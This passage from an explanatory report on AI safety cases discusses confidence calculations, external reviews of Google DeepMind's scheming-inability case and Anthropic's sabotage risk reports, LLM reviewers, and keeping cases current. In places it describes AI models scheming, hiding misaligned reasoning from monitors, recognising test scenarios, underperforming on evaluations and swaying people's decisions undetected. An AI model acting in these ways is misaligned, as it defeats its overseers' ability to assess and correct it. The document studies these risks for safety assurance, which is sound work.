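In earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby used both calculations, multiplying the confidences and adding up the doubts. They no longer recommend either for general use, because sub-claims can support a claim in different ways. The table shows some of their results for three sub-claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

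| How the sub-claims relate | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|
| All three are needed, and nothing is known about their dependence | At least 0.55 |
| All three are needed, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the risk | 0.85 |
| They remove the same doubts, so the weaker two add nothing | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole claim in a different, independent way | 0.997 |

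The same three numbers can therefore leave almost no doubt or a great deal. A company could raise its confidence figure more easily by describing its sub-claims as independent lines of support than by running better tests. Reviewers should check whether the sub-claims are independent before they look at the numbers.

Bloomfield and Rushby put the assumption of independence in a side-claim, which needs its own support. In one example, testing gives a team 95% confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, in which a program examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. If confidence in the side-claim is only 90%, the method gives 0.995 × 0.9, or about 89.6%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though static analysis found nothing wrong, because the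 multiplication leaves out the test results if the side-claim is false. A team unsure about independence could instead use the rule in the fourth row of the table, which would keep its confidence at 95%.

### A trial on a cyber argument

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues. They built the positive argument, searched for defeaters, considered residual doubts and then tried to calculate confidence. For the calculation, they expanded the part about novel attacks. They claim that the company will detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down.

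The argument has seven elements that need a probability. Three concern how well the evidence supports each stage, three are side-claims about that evidence, and the last is a side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay. Multiplying invented probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.17, and adding up the doubts gives a minimum confidence of zero. To reach 95% overall, each element would need about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about the future, and a full safety case would have many more elements.

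They also found that a more thorough case can get a worse score. Every added claim that isn't certain lowers the score, even if the team added it to make a hidden assumption visible. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but then the score depends on how generous they are.

Barrett and colleagues set up a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to obtain probabilities that others could reproduce. They gave the copies roles such as economist or futurist. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. This imitates the Delphi method, a standard way of combining the opinions of human experts.

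They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. By their measure of calibration (roughly, whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time), the panel did better than the site's human forecasters. They then used it to estimate how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 66% for evaluators choosing biased tasks under pressure. The eighth was 19%, for models scheming and resisting the training that testers use to bring out their abilities.

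When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. The procedure is therefore consistent, but 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. The Metaculus results also provide limited support, because each of those questions had a definite answer, whereas the defeater "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has no date on which anyone could mark it right or wrong. Barrett and colleagues regard the technique as preliminary and expect human experts to remain involved for now.

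Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they conclude that the numbers are useful for comparisons but not as absolute measures of confidence. For example, resolving the concern that novel attacks can go undetected for weeks would raise the invented figure of 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the concern that managers would ignore the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 0.20. Other things being equal, the team should work on detection first.

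Barrett and colleagues also expect that producing the numbers will improve safety cases. This is plausible, since a person who has to put a probability on a claim must first decide exactly what the claim means. But no second team examined the same argument without numbers, so the benefit might equally come from the search for defeaters.

### The dispute over numbers

Many safety engineers distrust such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical methods negatively and only one positively. The most detailed criticism is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report on 12 techniques. The techniques' proponents had mostly supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past systems.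 When Graydon and Holloway changed details of the examples, nine of the 12 techniques gave implausible answers.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these counterexamples and reply to them.

- **One weak claim among many.** If 19 sub-claims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, many techniques still give a high result. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a team using Assurance 2.0 would reject the weak sub-claim on logical grounds before calculating anything.
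- **Arbitrary divisions.** Two sub-claims with confidences of 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If an author splits the first into ten parts, each with 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because confidence in each part would normally be lower. A better answer is available in their own method, which can weight each part by its share of the risk. The ten parts would then have the same total weight as the original sub-claim, and the result would stay at 72.5%.
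- **An incomplete hazard list.** In one technique, reducing confidence that the list of hazards is complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowers confidence in safety only from about 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the list, so their result would fall almost to zero.

These replies deal with the counterexamples fairly well, but they don't answer the more basic objection that nobody has shown such numbers help people make better decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method mainly with worked examples, and admit that the probabilities in one were "plucked from the air". Their first reply also depends on people noticing the weak sub-claim, and the staff who signed off the Nimrod case without reading the reports would not have noticed one.

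*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives each claim separate scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so readers can distinguish missing evidence from evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this general approach a poor fit for Assurance 2.0, in which the team resolves any evidence against a claim before calculating confidence.

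Words can mislead decision-makers too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" differently. They also mention the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical estimates of risk although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. In Assurance 2.0, numbers therefore come after the logical argument and the search for defeaters, and can't replace either.

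Even a rough number can reveal a problem that words would hide. Let P be the probability that the safety argument is correct, R₁ the risk if it is correct, and R₂ the risk if it isn't. Bloomfield and Rushby give the overall risk as

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂.

Suppose Larch-1's team argues that the yearly chance of a hospital shutdown is one in 1,000, and is 95% confident in its argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance might be one in 50. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about two in 1,000, and just over half of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the team instead argued for a risk of one in ten million, the second term would still be one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed risk. To bring the overall risk near one in ten million, the company would need to be almost certain of the argument, or add safeguards that would still work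 if the argument were wrong.

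## Reviewing the case and deciding on it

Larch-1's team was 95% confident in its argument. Other people have little reason to adopt that figure, because the team also chose the tests and wants to release the model. They need a review by someone who didn't help write the case, and then a decision by someone who will be accountable for the result.

### What reviewers examine

Reviewers can examine the argument, the evidence and the process that produced both. They need a different kind of access for each, and a company may allow one kind and refuse another.

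| Object of review | Main question | Access needed | Example from Larch-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | If the lower claims are true, does the top-level claim follow? | The whole case, with its scope, definitions and assumptions | Could an attacker succeed with purchased code? |
| Evidence | Do the results support the claims above them? | Test designs, tools, thresholds and logs, and ideally the model itself | Were the testers' tools as good as an attacker's? |
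| Process | Did the company do the work in the way it describes? | Internal records, earlier drafts and staff to interview | Did the team leave out any sets of tests? |

A company can publish its argument so that anyone can review it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends letting trusted reviewers check the evidence by running tests themselves, reading representative transcripts and seeing how the results change under other conditions. A company that can't allow this should at least provide logs, examples of failures and near misses, and proof that the safeguards in the case were in use. If some material is confidential, the company should tell readers that it exists, explain its role in the argument and give trusted reviewers controlled access to it.

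Reviewers of the process depend most on the company, because it keeps the records and employs the witnesses. Reviewers can still catch a false account by comparing sources. If the outside firm that tested Larch-1 sent invoices for five sets of tests and the company's log lists only one, the difference needs to be explained.

### From first reading to recorded decision

In 2007, Kelly described a four-stage review, which *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) summarises. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks the notation, checks that the argument is complete enough to judge, and then tries to defeat it. The reviewer asks whether the argument is right only in the last stage. Kelly warns that reviewers who have to dig an argument out of hundreds of pages may end up commenting on its presentation. Authors often make this worse by assuming that reviewers know the system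 as well as they do.

A review of Larch-1, version 1.1, might go as follows. The steps are close to those in *Lessons from External Review*, with a decision added at the end.

1. Each reviewer reads the case alone and writes down doubts before talking to the others.
2. Together, they check that the case specifies the system, the setting, the harm, the period and the decision it supports. If something is missing, they send the case back.
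3. They list routes to harm themselves and only then look at the company's list.
4. They go through every claim, look for defeaters and judge how strongly the evidence supports it.
5. The company answers each objection by refuting it, changing the case or changing the system, and the reviewers check the answers.
6. The reviewers report which objections remain. The decision-maker approves the release, refuses it or asks for more work.

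Reading alone reduces groupthink. It also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws everybody missed. Suppose one reviewer lists 12 flaws and another lists 10, with six on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws. If she also found half of all the others, the total is about

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers will notice the obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

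The decision-maker should record the conditions of an approval and the reasons for it. For Larch-1, she might approve version 1.1 for registered firms for six months and note that nobody tested non-experts who had bought attack code. She would explain why she accepts this gap for now and commit to reopening the case if monitoring staff see a customer adapting such code. Without this record, a later team can't tell whether she knew about the gap.

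### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Authors who want to show that their system is safe are prone to confirmation bias and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Larch-1's team asked eight specialists what had stopped untrained attackers so far, and received a list of obstacles. If the team had also asked them how they would get an untrained friend past those obstacles, one of them would probably have mentioned buying code.

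Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, suggested in 2012 that assessors try to show that the system is *not* safe. *Lessons from External Review* calls this one of the most powerful ways to counter the bias of a case's authors. It also recommends that any case used for a deployment decision name the organisation as its author, instead of individual employees. This is because the organisation takes responsibility, and because people find personal criticism uncomfortable to give and receive.

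The easiest remedy is for authors to search for defeaters themselves, as in Hawkins's method. But they search with the same blind spots they had when writing the case, and finding a defeater doesn't resolve it. Google DeepMind listed several defeaters to its safety case on scheming, called them important and stated that the case would still hold in the near future. Reviewers of the case found no estimate of the remaining risk and no explanation of why that risk was acceptable.

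Independent reviewers bring different knowledge and have less reason to want a particular answer. How independent they are depends on who pays them, who chooses them and who controls publication. They also have to carry out the review, which QinetiQ's staff failed to do for the Nimrod safety case.

Another remedy is a second case arguing that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues proposed that decision-makers review such "risk cases" alongside safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. It adds that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that Clymer and colleagues give little detail about their proposal.

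The objection shows that risk cases have no record of success in defence, but it is a weaker reason to reject a second case. Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case", for example, was the safety case with a new name and a change of attitude. An authority that refuses to rename or replace a document hasn't judged whether a second document, written by different people, would improve its decisions.

A decision-maker could easily misuse a risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous. A critic can defeat a safety case by breaking one necessary step, but a risk case needs a complete argument and supporting evidence, and the developer controls most of that evidence. If the decision-maker chose whichever document was more convincing, the developer would gain by giving the people writing the risk case little time or access. A failed risk case is evidence of safety only if those people would probably have found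 a danger had there been one.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

*Lessons from External Review* shows how much outside reviewers can do with public documents. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. They claimed that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. They then used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities, which would rule out the harm if both are required.

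Stephen Barrett led a team of six, who each worked about one day a week for three months. They read the published case, Google DeepMind's safety framework and the model card (a short public description of the model). Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers had no hazard log and no description of the system as deployed.

They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it as research. The case covered "internal deployment", which might mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The claim in the diagram also ruled out any severe harm from a misaligned model, whereas the text mostly discussed harm through scheming.

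The reviewers then challenged the premise about stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody needed stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

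Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both examples are also accidents, and a saboteur would have to know in advance which change would do the damage. But a saboteur who needs to succeed only once could pass the change off as a mistake. The examples show that the premise needs evidence, though they don't prove that a model without exceptional stealth could do severe harm on purpose. The only support the reviewers found for the premise was a short analogy with human employees.

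The team found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the stealth of top humans on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. It reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. Two members tried to weigh the evidence with the kind of measure Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but its results weren't directly useful.

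The team also wrote three counter-cases. One covers the limits of the tests. In another, the team challenges the reliance on human oversight, partly by citing Google DeepMind's own finding that models could sway people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. In the third, they argue that test results can't justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the organisation, such as evidence that it controls changes to the model and protects its tests from tampering. All three are arguments that the safety case is inadequate, which is easier to establish than that Gemini is dangerous.

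The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If Google DeepMind meant the case only as research, the missing hazard log is a much smaller fault. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

The team reviewed a published paper, and the company had no chance to respond with a revised case. Many of the team's concerns came up in the first individual readings, so with closer contact the team could have returned the case early and asked for the missing material instead of reconstructing it. The review took about four person-months. Six people working full-time could have put in the same hours in about three weeks, although a company in a hurry may find even that too long.

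### Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had far more access when it reviewed the work of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. The report has the same parts as a safety case, though it isn't called one. It considers nine routes to catastrophe and makes the general claims that the model Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

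According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers unredacted drafts, sample test data and a critical review by one of its own teams. The reviewers also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including that nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming on tests.

One of Anthropic's answers proved doubtful. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down, and a clean transcript is then weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.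 Someone with only the finished report could hardly have discovered this.

The reviewers also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers. By the time they published, they had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. Such interviews are a good check in principle, but one is weak evidence. The reviewers also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model.

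METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument. It thought that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and might recognise tests without any visible sign. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion. The two sides settled more issues than the difference between these counts, because some of the remaining issues were new.

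In February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible, though with stronger reservations. The reviewers were "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, because the model might have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial.

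They also questioned how Anthropic had determined the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR notes that the follow-up may have put pressure on them. The five may also have misunderstood the question, but a reader who sees only "0 of 16" would not know that they had first answered differently.

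Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and revised its report after seeing a draft of the review. METR then withdrew two significant and six minor issues, and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. It published reviews of both versions of the report, and METR (2026) recommends the review of the original. Both reviews are useful because a company can remove an objection either by adding evidence or by deleting the sentence that prompted it. In May, METR (2026) also published two versions of a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research.

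The model was already on sale during the review. The reviewers counted its weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence, and wrote that they would otherwise have been less confident. This evidence isn't available before a release, so the same report might have received a less favourable verdict then.

Anthropic could also veto publication of the 2026 review. METR says Anthropic used its powers only to have one minor point reworded, but it wants future companies to be able only to redact sensitive information. Even an unused veto affects what readers can infer, because a very critical review might never have appeared. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so they would have noticed if it was never published.

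### Language models as reviewers

Since review takes so much time, Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of it. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used these to write prompts. They then asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review several assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, all in Goal Structuring Notation. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the models' strengths and mistakes by topic.

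Most of the models did relatively well, with DeepSeek-R1 first and GPT-4.1 second. But the models sometimes made things up, and some of their comments were too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models can assist human reviewers but can't yet replace them. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The three measures describe the quality of a review as a text, so a model could score well on a review of Larch-1's case that is coherent and informative but never mentions purchased attack code. A more direct test would be to plant known flaws in sound cases and count how many the model finds. If it found eight of ten and raised 24 false alarms, three quarters of its 32 comments would be wrong. It might still save time, because people can often check an objection faster than they can think of it. The greater danger is that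 people stop looking for flaws after a model reports none.

A model that receives only a diagram can review the argument but not the process, and it sees little of the evidence. If the company also used that model to draft the case, the model may miss its own mistakes. METR recommends that Anthropic use several models for its important internal reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements.

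### Whether the decision-maker understands

A person can rely on a sound safety case without understanding the system. Barrett and colleagues say that a good case used to be enough to show that its writers understood what they were doing. They think a good case is becoming less reliable evidence of that, because companies are under pressure to decide faster and AI can now produce coherent documents that nobody has thought through. For example, Larch-1's company could have one model draft the case and another review it, and a manager could approve it after reading the summary.

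If every claim is true, the manager's ignorance does no harm until something changes. A month after the approval, a customer might ask to connect Larch-1 to its own network, or a tester might report that the exercises were too easy. A manager who knows only that the case was sound can't tell which claims are now in doubt, or whether to stop selling the model while those claims are rechecked.

Barrett and colleagues propose two documents. One, the "Understanding Basis", combines a safety case built with Assurance 2.0 and an explanation of why the understanding in it is sufficient for the decision. Its writers show how the argument rests on evidence and whether its parts fit together. They also compare it with outside sources and explain any surprising differences. They must identify simplifications that are false but close enough to the truth to be useful. The seven tiers of attackers in the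 cyber template are probably an example, since real attackers don't fall neatly into seven groups. The writers should also be suspicious of a case that fits together too well, because somebody may have left out awkward facts.

The decision-maker writes the other document, a "Personal Understanding Statement", which is a small assurance case for the claim that the decision-maker understands enough to make this decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of an alternative. The decision-maker has to demonstrate five abilities for each subject. The table applies them to Larch-1's safety argument.

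| Ability | Possible question for the decision-maker |
|---|---|
| Reason | Why do the test scores support the claim about hospitals? |
| Explain | How would you describe the argument to a hospital manager? |
| Predict | What happens to the argument if customers can add their own tools? |
| Challenge | What is the best reason to think the argument is wrong? |
| Revise | What would have to change in the case if apprentices scored lower than you thought? |

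The decision-maker may rely on somebody else for part of the case if she knows what that part contributes and can justify her trust. She lists what she doesn't understand and records whether the decision depends on each item. For example, she may not need to know how the scoring software works if somebody has checked it. But if she doesn't know why the team compared non-experts with apprentices, she can't judge the main result, so she has to learn why, justify relying on somebody else, or decline to decide. She then gives a verdict on whether her understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

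Barrett and colleagues suggest deliberately inconvenient tests to keep the statement from becoming another form to sign. For example, the decision-maker might have to defend the case without AI help, or find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

The team tried the proposal on two subjects. In the RobotCorp role-play, where they had found Google DeepMind's case hard to reuse, they compared their own draft with a UK government report on employees who misuse their access. They noticed that the draft ignored the possibility that an AI agent could influence staff or help a malicious employee. When they began their personal statements, they had to admit gaps in their understanding of their own case.

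The other subject was the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. The team chose it because the stakes and the uncertainty are much higher than in a robot factory. They sketched an Understanding Basis for one interpretation of the argument and identified parts that were less well justified. Such a case has to rely more on theory and indirect evidence because there is no specific system to examine.

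Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody took the tests of understanding they devised. The trials therefore show that people can write these documents and may learn something from doing so, but not that the tests can distinguish a manager who understands a case from one who has prepared good answers. The person who developed the method also supported the team that tried it, so other teams may find it harder to use.

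The paper leaves open a further problem that arises in large companies. A chief executive may rely on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each can name somebody to trust, but the chief executive may lack the expertise to judge whether that trust is justified. If the engineers relied on a language model for part of the safety case, perhaps nobody in the chain understands that part.

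## When the case is written and how it is kept current

Larch-1 was already finished when reviewers examined its safety case. If a reviewer had objected that the training data contained thousands of working attack programs, the company could not have removed them without retraining the model. Suppose the company is planning a successor, Larch-2, and can start the safety case before it collects any data.

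### Two hazards and two starting dates

The company worries that Larch-2 might help an attacker by writing working attack code, because it was trained on many examples, or by finding unknown flaws in software. The team can make it much less likely to write attack code by keeping such code out of the training data. It can't train the model to be worse at finding flaws, because customers want to find the flaws in their own software. For that risk, the company can only restrict the release, for instance by selling access to registered firms and suspending any firm that probes somebody else's network.

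| | Case started at design | Case started just before release |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code in the training data | The team can filter it out | The team must train again, or argue that tests and safeguards are enough |
| Ability to find flaws | The team can plan restrictions and build the monitoring they need | The team can still restrict the release, with whatever monitoring exists by then |
| Reasons for design decisions | Staff record them as they decide | Staff reconstruct them from memory |

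A late start does less damage for the ability to find flaws, since the company needs test results from the finished model before it can decide how strict to be. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer may be able to offer a model with dangerous capabilities through a suitably restricted API if its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests consistently. They add that the developer should not give outsiders the weights, and needs highly reliable safeguards before it lets customers train the model further.

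Starting a safety case late can be expensive if the training data contains attack code. Suppose that filtering the data costs £1 million and training the model again costs £50 million. If a late safety case would force the company to retrain with probability q, waiting has an expected cost of q × £50 million, so filtering first is cheaper whenever q is above 2%. This assumes that the company would retrain, but a team that discovers the problem a week before release has a strong financial incentive to decide that its tests and safeguards are good enough.

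Filtering has limits too. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan discuss a model that learned how to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons during pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text. They think there is too much text for developers to remove the hazard completely. In their example, the developer trains the model with human feedback, then adds a technique called deliberative alignment to reduce harmful answers further. The risk owner may also have to accept some extra sycophancy from the feedback training. None of these measures changes the data, so a developer could carry them all out after pretraining. The example is therefore a weak illustration of why an early start matters, although the paper mentions elsewhere that developers can alter pretraining to limit such knowledge.

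Kelly gives an example from a British Nuclear Fuels plant at Sellafield. Engineers developed the design into a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards so serious that nobody could write a convincing safety case. The company redesigned the plant at great expense, again without considering the safety case, and ran into different problems. Only the third redesign, which took account of the safety case from the start, produced a plant that the company could argue was safe. Kelly remarks that few practitioners are willing to publicise such failures, so it is hard to know how common they are.

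A late start can also weaken the argument. According to Kelly, people who have to defend an existing design tend to rely more on probabilities and less on explicit design features, which are often more convincing. After a late start, Larch-2's team could say only that the model had failed 200 tests, not that it had also seen almost no attack code. The lack of exposure is a separate reason to believe the test results, though it doesn't prove inability, since a good programmer can work out how to write such code.

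### Drafts at each stage

Older industries deal with this by requiring several versions of the case. Kelly describes a UK defence software standard that requires three. The table adds what each might contain for Larch-2.

| Draft | When | What it must establish | Larch-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | After the team has defined and reviewed the requirements | Scope, main hazards, planned argument and expected kinds of evidence | The team will filter out attack code and then test whether the model can write it |
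| Interim | After the initial design and first validation work | An argument that fits the design as it now stands | The filter caught 97 of 100 attack programs planted in the data, and a small trial model failed every task |
| Operational | Just before service | Complete evidence that the system meets its requirements | Larch-2, version 2.0, failed in all of 200 attempts |

The team writes the preliminary draft before there is a detailed design to analyse, mainly to get the customer or regulator to agree to the approach before the developer has spent much money. Kelly sketches one for a car's braking system, with claims that the engineers have dealt with every hazard, that the brakes comply with the law, safety standards and best practice, and that they are safer than existing brakes. The sketch has no test results or definition of "best practice" yet, but a regulator could already object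 to the plan.

An AI company could include a forecast of the model's capabilities at this stage. Clymer and colleagues suggest extrapolating from the relationship between capability and training compute. Forecasts can be wrong, especially about a particular skill, so the team has to replace them with measurements as soon as it has a model to test.

The milestones differ between industries. The operators of the Sizewell B nuclear power station presented safety cases before loading fuel, before generating power and before supplying the national grid. An AI company might choose the start of training, first use by its own staff and first use by customers.

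Bishop and Bloomfield expect the basic structure of the argument to stay much the same from draft to draft while the status of the evidence changes. For example, the test coverage the team achieved replaces the coverage it planned. Some assumptions, such as how often a component fails, may still be unverified when the system is ready. The approval may then be conditional, with these "areas of concern" monitored in operation.

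Dated drafts can also reveal that a team has left out tests. If Larch-2's preliminary draft listed five planned sets of tests and the operational draft includes only one, a reviewer can ask what happened to the other four. But starting drafts early has a drawback, because people who have argued for two years that Larch-2 will be safe may be slow to notice signs that it is unsafe.

### The criticism of release-time cases

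Feakins and colleagues think that most work on safety cases for AI has neglected this practice and relies on finding no problems at release. They base this criticism, which includes their complaint about Clymer and colleagues' method, on an illustrative list of 13 research papers, sketches and company policies.

The criticism matters because Clymer and colleagues, like Buhl and colleagues, justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other safety-critical industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this precedent is irrelevant if AI developers borrow the name and leave out the techniques. The inference is sound. An argument written just before release might still be useful, but its supporters would need to justify it without relying on that precedent.

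As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues diagram an argument about the dangers of weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment (when a model only appears to share its developers' goals). For each danger, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various systems, so the diagram shows what such a safety case would look like but not whether a developer could complete one for a single model.

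Clymer and colleagues deliberately restrict their method to deployment decisions, including decisions to use a model inside the company. They say others could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues object that this restriction separates stages that affect each other. But Clymer and colleagues do want auditors to keep checking after release whether the case still holds, and to revoke the approval if it doesn't. A developer must also have the system reassessed to extend its deployment window. The criticism therefore applies mainly to how they treat the period before release.

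Buhl and colleagues go further towards the older practice by advising developers to sketch the argument during development, use the sketch to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and keep records that may later serve as evidence. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it brief. Buhl and colleagues' example safety case supports the critics, because none of its five items of evidence records a decision made during training. The items are a report on risks, a consultation with experts, capability tests, a report by outside testers and a forecast of later improvements.

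*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) discusses steps during development. Feakins and colleagues say it proposes a separate safety case for pretraining, and they object that this splits up a closely connected process, when one strength of a safety case is that it considers the system as a whole. They also read the paper as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for systems with low capabilities. They suggest that these arguments matter more for very capable and opaque systems, because the people who run such systems need to be especially careful.

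A separate case for pretraining lets somebody refuse before the company pays for the training run. Older industries also divide their cases, by milestone at Sizewell B and by subsystem in Bishop and Bloomfield's method. Division becomes dangerous when nobody checks how the parts fit together. For example, Larch-2's release case might rely on the pretraining case's conclusion that the data contain almost no attack code. If another team then trains the model on new data, that conclusion may no longer be true of the model on sale. The release case should list the earlier conclusion as an assumption, and somebody should check it again after each round of training.

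### Whether testing can stop

Feakins and colleagues also criticise Bowen and colleagues for claiming that safety evaluations need to confirm only one compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Bowen and colleagues present the claim as an alternative view and argue against it. On that view, a developer can show either that the model without safeguards lacks dangerous capabilities or that the model with safeguards reliably refuses dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues want developers to test both. If a company tests only the capabilities of a harmless model, it won't know whether its safeguards would work on a more dangerous successor.

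Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024, using questions about chemistry that could help someone make weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% correctly, but on 39 openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 only 10% to 15%. If 60% is the highest acceptable score for knowledge, o1 might be suitable for release through an API, while GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release. A test of knowledge alone would not have shown this difference. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. They do not regard the results as definitive.

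Bowen and colleagues argue that tests have uses beyond the safety case, but they do not challenge the idea that testing for the case is finished once the case is convincing. Feakins and colleagues challenge the idea itself, arguing that evaluation in safety engineering continues after release. Armed forces, for example, keep re-evaluating how they would deal with problems in their equipment until they retire it. If a developer stopped testing Larch-2 after its approval, its safety case would apply only to the model as it was on the day of approval.

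### A procedure for updates

Bishop and Bloomfield call the safety case a "living document", and Feakins and colleagues call it dynamic. Neither term specifies what a company should do in practice, but the published advice can be combined into five steps.

1. Record every assumption and the claims that depend on it.
2. For each assumption, name an observation that would show it to be false.
3. Decide who will look for this observation, and how often.
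4. If it occurs, mark every claim that depends on the assumption as unsupported, up to the top-level claim.
5. Repair the argument or the system and reissue the case. If that isn't possible, restrict or withdraw the system.

For Larch-2, the record might begin like this.

| Assumption | Observation that would break it | Who looks, and when | Claim at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training data have gone through the filter | More than one document in 1,000 contains attack code | Data team, before each round of training | Larch-2 can't write attack code |
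| Larch-2 refuses at least 98% of requests for help with an attack | Ten or more failures in 200 test requests | Monitoring staff, weekly | Safeguards stop most misuse |
| Only the company has the weights | A copy appears elsewhere | Security team, continuously | The company can suspend attackers |

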